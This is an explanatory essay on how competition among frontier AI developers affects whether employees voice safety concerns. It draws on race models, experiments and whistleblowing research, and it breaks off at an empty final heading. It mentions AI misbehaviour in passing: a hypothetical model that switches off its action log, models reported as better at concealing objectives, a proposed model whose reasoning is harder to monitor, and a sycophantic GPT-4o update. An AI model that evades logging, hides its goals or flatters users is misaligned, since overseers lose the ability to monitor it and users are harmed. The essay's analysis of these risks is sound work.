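# How competition between AI developers affects whether staff and executives voice safety concerns

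## The argument and the background it needs

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general AI models and compete hard with one another. Critics, many of them current or former employees, argue that this competition discourages people inside the companies from raising safety concerns. They say that a warning about a new model can delay its release, and that a rival will use the time. As a result, they argue, staff either keep their worries to themselves or speak up and see the work continue anyway, and executives who watch the same rivals have their own reasons not to listen.

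Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, made a version of this argument when he resigned in September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He wrote that staff at Anthropic understand the dangers well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Samuel Marks, who led a safety team at Anthropic and was not resigning, publicly agreed with much of this. He wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction but keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

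Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Frontier developers are in a race, meaning a contest in which much of the reward goes to whoever is first, so that any delay has a price.
2. A race raises the price of delay and so lowers the care that each developer takes.
3. A safety warning is in effect a proposal to delay.
4. An employee who warns therefore expects a high cost and little effect.
5. Executives face the same pressure, from rivals and from investors.

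The conclusion is that risks known inside go unsaid or unheeded.

Researchers have built formal models of why a race might make developers less careful, but the argument also depends heavily on the claim that a warning means a delay, which is not always true. If a tester finds a flaw that an engineer can fix in an afternoon, reporting it doesn't require a delay, and it may save her company from a scandal. Nolan reported that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic go further and deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. When a powerful model does stray, however, the consequences can be worse. The claim that warnings cause delay is most likely to hold when the concern is serious and has no quick fix, which is also when silence would do the most harm.

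A second gap is that raising a concern may harm the company without harming the person who raises it. Some early evidence on this comes from a report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, whose staff spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) recounts what some of those employees said in private. One worried about what the report called a "lax approach to safety" that stemmed from a desire not to slow down. Many of those who shared concerns expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public, and they feared this at least as much as losing their salary. The remarks are anonymous and were relayed by people recommending government action, so they show that some insiders reasoned this way in 2024, but not how many.

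### The race in 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, lead the industry. The other large American developers are Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX). Chinese companies such as Moonshot are some months behind.

AI developers compete most visibly for customers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*, OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for business customers, have spent heavily on chips, data centres and talent, and have cut the prices of some models. A model also earns most of its money while it is new. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which draws on the company's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it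 sells shares to the public. Roughly, if a model sells well for six months before a rival's next release overtakes it, delaying its release by one month loses a sixth of that time, unless the rival is late too.

OpenAI saw how fast customers react in the autumn of 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue stood at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook, and that people familiar with the matter attributed much of the shortfall to the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. But customers were reacting to a disappointing model, not a late one, so the episode gives developers as much reason to take more time as to take less.

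The developers need capital too, mostly to pay for computing. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling $81 billion of shares in the largest stock offering on record, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. By then its leases and other contracts committed it to $900 billion of spending on computing over several years, with $70 billion of that due within twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*. Yeni Şafak counts at least $417 billion that Anthropic must pay whatever happens to its business, so the company cannot simply stop selling for a while.

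Some of the money comes from companies with an interest in fast AI development. Alongside the public offering, seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each (Observer, *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO*, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips Anthropic needs to expand. Google sells it cloud computing and also owns one of its main rivals. The shares generally carry no vote, so any influence these investors have comes through money and contracts.

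OpenAI is in the weaker position. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a public listing, which it has since moved to the first half of 2027. It wanted to raise $30 billion in September, but by December it was struggling to raise $20 billion from private investors, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a Brazilian account of Financial Times reporting. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic. An OpenAI employee who proposes a delay in the months before the listing has to convince managers who need good news for investors.

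AI researchers are scarce enough that developers compete for them. Anthropic said it would use some of the money it raised to hire and retain employees, according to Observer. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, left it in the summer of 2026 for OpenAI, where she leads work on recursive self-improvement.

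The contest that matters most to the argument is the race to recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". No developer had reached that point when the company published the definition in June 2026, but AI already does much of the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. At that rate, a one-month pause means forgoing as much progress as used to take nearly two months.

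The market for today's AI models does not look like a race in which the first to arrive takes much of the reward. None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the lead for long, Yeni Şafak notes, and models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Being first has so far given a company only a few months' advantage. The belief in a lasting reward rests on automated research, where a developer could use better AI to build better AI still and pull away from everyone else. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making this Anthropic's core business plan, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails. Nobody knows yet whether such a lead would last. That may not matter much for the argument about warnings, since people's behaviour depends on what they and their managers believe about the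 reward.

Anthropic conceded in its IPO prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't restrict themselves in the same way. It also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Going public can also push a company to disclose safety concerns. A company that sells shares has to tell investors about its risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and said that people "within our organization" share this concern. Such warnings are deliberately general, and a reader learns little from them about what a particular model did in a particular test. thezvi thinks the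 filing, despite its length, plays the danger down.

### The route a concern takes

Developers organise this differently, and outsiders see little of it, but a concern about a model usually starts with a tester. Before a release, testers probe the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to build a weapon or break into a network, and for bad conduct of its own, such as hiding what it is doing. A tester who finds something tells a manager. If the manager thinks it serious, it goes to a safety committee, a group of senior staff who weigh the results and advise on whether to release. From there it can go to the board of directors, who can overrule the chief executive, and finally to a regulator. (The European Union's AI Act and a law that California enacted in 2025 both contain duties to report certain serious incidents.)

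Somebody has to decide at each of these points whether to pass the concern on. Even if each person or group passes on four concerns in five, only about two in five get through all four handovers between the tester and the regulator (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). Much of that filtering is useful, since a board that heard every concern could not give them all proper attention. But more senior people are also closer to the release schedule, and competition may make everyone in the chain a little less willing to pass on bad news. These small changes multiply, so if each person or group passes on three concerns in five, only about one in eight reaches the regulator.

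The people with final authority over a company are not always independent of its management either. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect a majority of the board. But the founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and thezvi concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. A safety concern escalated to the top may therefore be decided by the people who set the schedule.

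The committee's response to a finding depends partly on the company's safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If the company has promised to stop whenever a model can do some specified thing, the tester only has to show that the model can do it. Otherwise, she also has to persuade colleagues who are working toward a launch date that the company should stop.

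Anthropic moved some way from the first arrangement towards the second in February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, reports that version 3.0 of the company's framework replaced a commitment to pause with nonbinding goals, regular risk reports, and review by outside experts in certain cases. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". He was giving the second premise as the reason for the change. A finding on its own now obliges the company to do less. It doesn't follow that testers at Anthropic now say less, and the risk reports may give their findings a wider audience than before.

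All this matters more because outsiders often can't run the same tests on a model that is not yet public. The Indian Express reported that METR, during an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal research, learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. Staff were already working with them, and in informal polls and interviews, those who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. For months, then, only Anthropic's employees and the people the company chose to let in could have noticed something wrong with these models. Problems may become harder for even this group to notice. Anthropic's models increasingly do its safety research and have become better at concealing their objectives, and the company told investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline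 as a result".

### Silence, being overruled and non-disclosure

People who complain that AI companies suppress warnings can mean several different things. An invented case helps to separate them.

Suppose two testers, Ana and Ben, each notice that a model their company plans to release sometimes switches off the log that records its actions. Ana tells no one because she expects that a report would delay the launch and annoy her team. This is silence, which means withholding a concern. A third tester who saw the same behaviour and honestly thought it harmless would not be silent in this sense, because she would have no concern to withhold. Ben uses his voice by reporting the behaviour to the safety committee, which has the power to act. The committee accepts that the behaviour is real but overrules him and approves the launch on schedule. The company then publishes a safety report on the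 model that omits the finding, and tells no regulator. This is non-disclosure, which is an act of the company regardless of what Ana and Ben did.

A confidential hotline might help Ana, but it would not help Ben, whose report had already reached the people in charge. A law requiring companies to publish test results would make Ben's finding public but not Ana's, since the company cannot publish what nobody has told it. The committee may also have been right. If a second log catches everything the first one misses, overruling Ben was ordinary management, although leaving his finding out of the report would still be non-disclosure.

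Real events are harder to classify as voice or silence. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 letter that called for tools to slow the automation of AI development, so they were not silent on that subject. Yet The Irish Times reported that when Coxon resigned, one of his colleagues at Anthropic wrote in a group chat among workers, "It's what we've all been saying", and added that the only change was that it was now "public-facing". Talk among colleagues counts as voice only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Some employees did then urge top executives to pause.

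The evidence for each problem also comes from a different source. A person who is overruled can usually point to a memo or a meeting. Non-disclosure is discovered when a document leaks or an outside evaluator finds what the company left out. Silence leaves no record, so researchers have to ask people about it in surveys or interviews and rely on their willingness to answer.

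## Why a race lowers care

Companies in most industries compete hard, and most don't respond by making their products dangerous. If a race lowers AI developers' care, as the second premise holds, competition can't be the only cause. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model that helps identify what else is involved, and later researchers have extended the model or built on its ideas.

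### One leader and one follower

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which represents its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working as intended and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

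A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A purely commercial firm with no hatred of its rivals will also have a high e if the winner takes most of the market. This is how the model includes the first premise, that much of the reward goes to whoever is first.

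Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the follower by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the follower, because the leader's AI works with probability s and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. Overtaking is worth at most s − Δ. So the follower does better by overtaking when

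s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e.

A leader who takes more care than Δ/e therefore gives the follower a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake, which forces the leader to cut too. Armstrong and colleagues imagine the teams lowering their safety a little at a time in response to one another until the leader's safety reaches Δ/e, where the follower no longer gains by cutting further. If the gap is at least as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

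If e = 0.5, losing is half as bad as a disaster. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the follower 0.5, a wide gap of 0.4. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 percent. To overtake, the follower would have to choose a safety level below 0.4, which would make winning worth less than 0.4 to it. Losing is already worth 0.4 (half of 0.8), so it stays behind.

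If the follower's capability is instead 0.8, the gap narrows to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If the leader kept its safety at 0.3, the follower could overtake it by setting its own safety just under 0.2. The follower's payoff would then be just under 0.2, compared with 0.15 if it lost.

In the narrow case, the leader is just as skilled and cares just as much about disaster, but its rival is closer behind. If the leader responded to a warning by raising its safety from 0.2 to 0.3, it would lose the race, while a leader with a gap of 0.5 or more could act on every warning and still win.

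The result depends just as much on e. If coming second were nearly as good as coming first, say e = 0.1, even the narrow gap would allow complete safety. Today's market looks closer to that case than the developers' plans do, because a lead now lasts a few months. Their belief that automated research could bring a lasting lead raises e.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams are safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. For two teams whose aversion to losing is at its maximum (e = 1) and whose capabilities can range from 0 to 2, the paper's formulas give a zero risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both.

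When skill matters a lot, a team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities has little reason to cut safety, because doing so only slightly improves its chance of winning. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety, but it wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong leader will also cut safety if another strong team is close behind. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when teams care less about losing and skill matters little.

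This finding is about capabilities, so it gives no reason to hide what a company knows about the dangers of its own model. In practice, though, a test for dangerous abilities often reveals both what a model can do and how dangerous it is.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. In the Armstrong model, this is always true when capabilities are public or when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the AI's expected harm to them exceeds its expected benefit. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that firms do this because a catastrophe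 would hit them even if they stayed out, and taking part gives them a chance to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate the size of the effect. In the main example, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a shared limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. Most of the difference comes from fear of losing the lead. A company without that fear would accept another month's delay in exchange for about one-eleventh of the reduction in danger that a racing company would require. However, Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario, then set the strength of competition in the model so that the companies would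 race at that speed. The results therefore show that a race could matter a great deal, but they don't measure the effect of the real one.

Not every model ends in a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms can both pause if their AI is not too far ahead of safety research.

### When competition erodes care and when it doesn't

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines when real companies would behave like the teams in the Armstrong model. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. They expect competition to erode responsible development if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, several companies are close together with none holding an entrenched lead, and the money and time spent on safety could have sped up development instead. The pressure is the same when the race has no end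 point and companies must keep advancing to stay ahead.

The advantage of being first may turn out to be weak. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries this has been worth more than an early start.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible reason, according to Askell and colleagues, is that regulators, courts and customers make them pay for their failures. Each of these works only under certain conditions:

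- Customers reward care when they prefer safer products and can tell which ones are safer, either before they buy or from the harm that a product does afterwards.
- Liability rewards care when a court can trace the harm to a company and the company is able to pay for it.
- Regulation rewards care when officials can measure the risk, keep up with the technology, and stop companies from moving somewhere laxer.

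A company has little reason to protect its reputation with customers and regulators unless it also expects to deal with them for years.

AI developers meet these conditions only in part. A business that buys access to a model can see whether the model writes working code but can't easily judge whether it would help someone make a weapon. Developers may misjudge this too. Much of the possible harm would fall on people who aren't customers, and a large enough disaster would exceed what any company or insurer could pay. If progress came in a sudden leap, the winner might not need its customers' goodwill. In 2019 Askell and colleagues found little regulation aimed at AI. Europe and California have since passed some, so the third condition is now closer to being met.

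### People in a laboratory race

While theory describes what calculating players would do, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment with people. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company in a technology race.

In each round, the two players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further then won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

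Choosing Unsafe put the eventual winner at risk of a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40 percent chance of losing everything. Losers faced no setback, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

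Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, the 90 percent group played no more safely than the 60 percent group, and people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict who would choose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and far more of its members were from South Africa. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices is no longer statistically clear in an analysis of the later rounds that adjusts for nationality and other traits.

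After these predictions failed, a search for other patterns found that the clearest was imitation. Players had more than twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had just done so.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 57 percent of the time. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis excludes each player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a reckless rival than that falling behind makes them reckless.

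Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so nobody knows how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe alone, which matters for the second premise. More than half of all choices were Unsafe, but Unsafe paid more in every round, so it would tempt even a player without a rival.

A follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), had seven language models play the two-player game and found that their choices differed widely. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time, and three Gemini models from Google between 73 and 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for the human players.

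They also tested two of the models in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often in last place (33 percent) than in the lead (20 percent), while GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 percent of the time whatever its position. Telling a model to play a bolder or more cautious executive changed its behaviour far more than its position did.

It isn't clear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues thoroughly checked comprehension in only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules almost perfectly but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The results are some evidence of how these models respond to prompts, and very little evidence of how companies behave.

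### The objection that safety sells

Some people in the industry say competition should make companies take more care, not less, because safety attracts customers and an accident ruins the firm that caused it.

Anthropic is the usual example of a developer with a commercial reason to put safety first. Fortune (2025) contrasted Anthropic, which courts business customers, with consumer companies, which make money from attention and have weaker reasons to prioritize safety. Another Fortune profile of the company included a passage headed "Safety leads to sales". Observer's *As OpenAI and Anthropic Race Toward IPOs, Trust Becomes the Real Product* (2026) likewise argued that businesses value a model that behaves consistently because they are building their operations around it.

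The Armstrong model can include both halves of the objection, though they change different parts of it. If safety attracts customers, precautions lower a company's score by less. Suppose each unit of safety lowers the score by only half a unit. The follower must then give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader can keep twice as much, and in the narrow case its safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If safety raised the score on balance, it would no longer conflict with winning.

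If an accident ruins the firm at fault, that firm's payoff from a disaster should be lower than its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues set the payoff at 0 for everyone. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that this assumes a disaster hits all firms equally. Suppose instead that the firm that causes the disaster gets −1 while its rivals still get 0. In the narrow case, the leader's safety rises to 0.8. The follower would have to go below 0.7 to overtake. Even at 0.7, a 70 percent chance of 1 and a 30 percent chance of −1 are together worth only 0.4, which is no more than the follower gets by letting the leader win.

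With e at 0.5 throughout, the leader's safety comes out as follows:

| Version of the model | Wide gap (0.4) | Narrow gap (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Safety costs half as much of the score | 1 | 0.4 |
| The firm that causes a disaster gets −1 | 1 | 0.8 |

A penalty that falls on the firm at fault could undo most of the damage that a close race does, but it is unclear whether AI developers face such a penalty. In 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so agreeable that it encouraged a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing voices. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted that it had damaged people's trust. Yet according to Observer, the company's valuation rose about tenfold, to more than $850 billion, over a period of just over two years that included the episode. A more harmful failure might cost a company far more.

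Customers can also press developers to loosen their safeguards. Eadicicco and Goldman (2026) reported in *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about* that in February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how the military could use its AI or lose a $200 million contract. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also told an interviewer that the company was under enormous commercial pressure and that "all this safety stuff we do" made it harder, according to Fortune (2026).

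The laboratory race had this kind of penalty, since after a setback the winner lost everything and the loser lost nothing. Players still chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when a winner who always chose it had a 90 percent chance of losing everything. They were playing for only a few pounds, though, and an executive who could lose a company might be more careful.

The objection is weakest for the disasters that worry the critics most, because a catastrophe that harms everyone doesn't hurt the firm that caused it more than its rivals. Models disagree about whether a worse shared disaster makes competitors more careful. In the Armstrong model it does, because a rival's victory seems less bad by comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI first, and finds that the size of the disaster doesn't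 affect their choice. The risk at that moment is the same whoever goes first, so holding back protects nobody.

The cost of a disaster matters again if each developer believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. This adds an incentive to go first equal to that cost multiplied by the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. A developer that puts its own AI's chance of being safe at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent will race harder the worse it thinks a disaster would be. Coxon described much the same reasoning among Anthropic's staff when he resigned.

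Tan finds that a penalty on the side that deploys an unsafe system restores caution. To bring caution to the level that is best for both sides together, the penalty would have to be twice the loss either side would suffer in the disaster, and no company or state could pay that much for a global catastrophe. Smaller penalties still help, especially against accidents that people would survive.

### Companies as single minds

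In all these models, a company is a single decision-maker. A team in the Armstrong model picks its level of safety knowing exactly what risk that brings. It has no tester who might find a flaw or manager who might not want to hear about it. The experiment has the same limitation, because a single person played each company.

A company that behaved like the leader in the narrow case would know of the danger and go ahead anyway, as the committee that overruled Ben did. It would have a reason to welcome every warning, since it couldn't aim for a safety level of 0.2 without knowing how dangerous its AI was. Ana kept quiet because she expected speaking up to hurt her, but none of these models includes employees, so they can't show that a race makes anyone keep quiet.

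## How an employee decides whether to speak

Researchers were studying why people like Ana keep quiet long before the AI industry existed. The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the basic terms in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A member of an organisation that is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or try to put it right by complaining, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people put off leaving and try voice first.

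Exit and voice also affect each other. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could easily leave. But when leaving is easy, fewer people bother to complain, and those who care most about quality tend to leave first. AI developers compete so hard for researchers that both effects should be strong. A safety researcher with offers from two rivals risks little by being blunt with her manager. But she can also take one of the offers, and her team would then lose the person most likely to object.

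Leaving an organisation does little for people whom its failures will affect anyway. An official who resigns over a reckless foreign policy still has to live through the war, so she may stay to keep whatever influence she has. Hirschman, writing during the Vietnam War, thought that officials in this position tended to stay too long and object too softly. An AI researcher who thinks the technology could endanger everyone has the same reason to stay and to limit her objections.

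### Fear, futility, doubt and loyalty

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken asked why whole organisations fall quiet, and not just timid individuals. They start with managers who dislike bad news and believe that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. These managers keep decisions to themselves and create few ways for staff to pass criticism upward. Employees discuss their experiences and come to share a belief that speaking about problems is pointless, dangerous or both.

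That paper was theoretical. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin then interviewed 40 employees in consulting, finance and other industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Eighty-five percent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a boss even though they thought it was important. About three in ten said they feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers, and nearly as many feared damaging a relationship. A quarter thought speaking up would change nothing, and slightly fewer feared punishment. The sample is small and not random, but it is a useful baseline because these employees were not in a race to develop a technology.

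Many of them may never have seen a colleague suffer for speaking. James Detert and Amy Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), found that people carry unspoken rules about when it is unsafe to speak to someone more senior, and apply them without checking whether they fit the boss they actually have. They identified five:

- A boss will take criticism of a project as criticism of herself.
- You need solid data, or a solution, before you raise a problem.
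- You don't go over your boss's head.
- You don't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms your career.

In Detert and Edmondson's surveys, these beliefs helped predict who stayed silent even after they controlled for personality and the boss's behavior. Staff at an AI company could therefore keep concerns to themselves even if they had tolerant managers and the company had no close rival. The rule about solid data is a particular problem for safety testers, who often find odd results that would take weeks to investigate.

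So Ana may keep quiet about the log because she fears a penalty, thinks the committee will approve the release whatever she says, or doubts her own reading of the evidence. Or she may believe that her company has to stay ahead because whoever overtakes it would be worse, which is loyalty to the mission more than to her employer. Offering her anonymity would help only with the fear of a penalty.

Employees' doubt about whether a concern is new gets less attention than their fear of speaking up, though secrecy between teams makes that doubt worse. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022 before its release, recalled in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the testers did not know what the company had already seen or tried. He also cited a former OpenAI employee who often couldn't tell the person sitting next to him what he was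 working on. A company that fears its rivals has good reason to share research only with those who need to know, but an employee who sees only one piece of a project can't easily tell whether the company already knows about an alarming result.

### A rule for speaking

These reasons can go into one inequality. An employee speaks if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that speaking will change the decision, H is the harm that the change would avert, and C is the personal cost she expects. Fear is a high C and futility is a low p. Doubt shrinks H, because she has to multiply the harm by the chance that she is right about it.

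Suppose that fixing the log would take three months (all the numbers here are invented). Ana would mind the harm from the flawed model as much as losing her job, so she scores each at 100. If her company has no rival, she thinks that speaking up would give her a 30 percent chance of getting the release postponed and a 10 percent chance of losing her job. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 100 = 30 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so she speaks.

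If the company has a rival two months behind, a three-month delay would lose it the lead. Ana therefore halves her estimated chance of success to 15 percent and doubles her estimated chance of dismissal to 20 percent. She also thinks it 60 percent likely that the rival will release a model that does the same damage anyway, so stopping her own company would reduce the expected harm by only 40. The expected benefit of speaking is now 0.15 × 40 = 6, which is less than her expected loss of 20, so she says nothing.

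| What the rival changes | Chance of success (p) | Harm averted (H) | Value of speaking | Personal cost (C) | Does Ana speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no rival) | 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| Only the chance of success | 0.15 | 100 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Only the harm averted | 0.30 | 40 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| Only the personal cost | 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| All of them | 0.15 | 40 | 6 | 20 | No |

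A race between developers can make a warning slightly riskier, somewhat less likely to work and a good deal less useful. The employee would still speak after any one of these changes, but not after any two. Competition can therefore silence someone without frightening them very much.

The example depends heavily on the fix taking three months. If it took three weeks, the company would lose some sales but would still be first, and Ana's managers would have much less reason to refuse her. The third premise, that a warning is in effect a proposal to delay, therefore matters most when the fix would use up much of the company's lead, as many fixes would when leads are short.

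### "A rival will release it anyway"

People in every industry keep quiet because they are afraid or think speaking up is futile. Giving the harm less weight, as Ana does, is different because it only makes sense if another AI developer is about to do the same thing as her company.

Employees may also discount the value of speaking up too heavily because a rival could release a similar model. The discount is justified only if the rival's model has the same fault and a second faulty model wouldn't add to the harm. A log that sometimes switches itself off is probably specific to one company's software, so the discount should be close to zero, but a worry that any model this capable could help someone build a weapon applies to the rival's model too. If each model would defraud its own customers, fixing one protects half the victims whatever the rival does. Even when the discount is justified,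 the world gets two more months before the harm begins, which helps if people can use the time to prepare.

Some companies have written a version of the discount into their rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) notes that some developers define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have deployed, citing documents from Meta and OpenAI. At a company with such a rule, a committee can agree with Ana about the danger and still find it acceptable because a model on the market already poses it. The competing model then reduces her chance of changing the decision as well as the harm she would avert.

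Nobody inside one company knows for certain what a rival will do. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* imagines OpenAI's chief executive telling researchers to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because otherwise Anthropic will build it first. In the story, organised staff call their counterparts at Anthropic and ask whether they would also refuse to build it. Ana's 60 percent, like the chief executive's claim, is a guess about a rival, and if she has heard it mostly from managers who want to launch, she has reason to think it's too high.

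Loyalty to the mission can lead an employee to think that a delay would do more harm than good. Suppose Ana thinks a delay would avert 40 units of harm but cause 50 by letting this rival take the lead. She would not ask for one even if her job were perfectly safe, and no hotline or legal protection would change her mind. Coxon described much the same belief among his colleagues at Anthropic.

But this is a reason not to demand a delay, and a much weaker reason to hide the finding. If the people on the committee share Ana's view of the rival, they can hear about the log, weigh it against the lead they would lose by delaying, and release the model anyway. To stay silent on these grounds, she has to think they would be too cautious, and critics of the industry don't usually accuse its executives of that. Employees who are loyal to the mission seem more likely to report a problem and then accept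 the committee's decision than to hide it.

### What speaking costs and what it achieves

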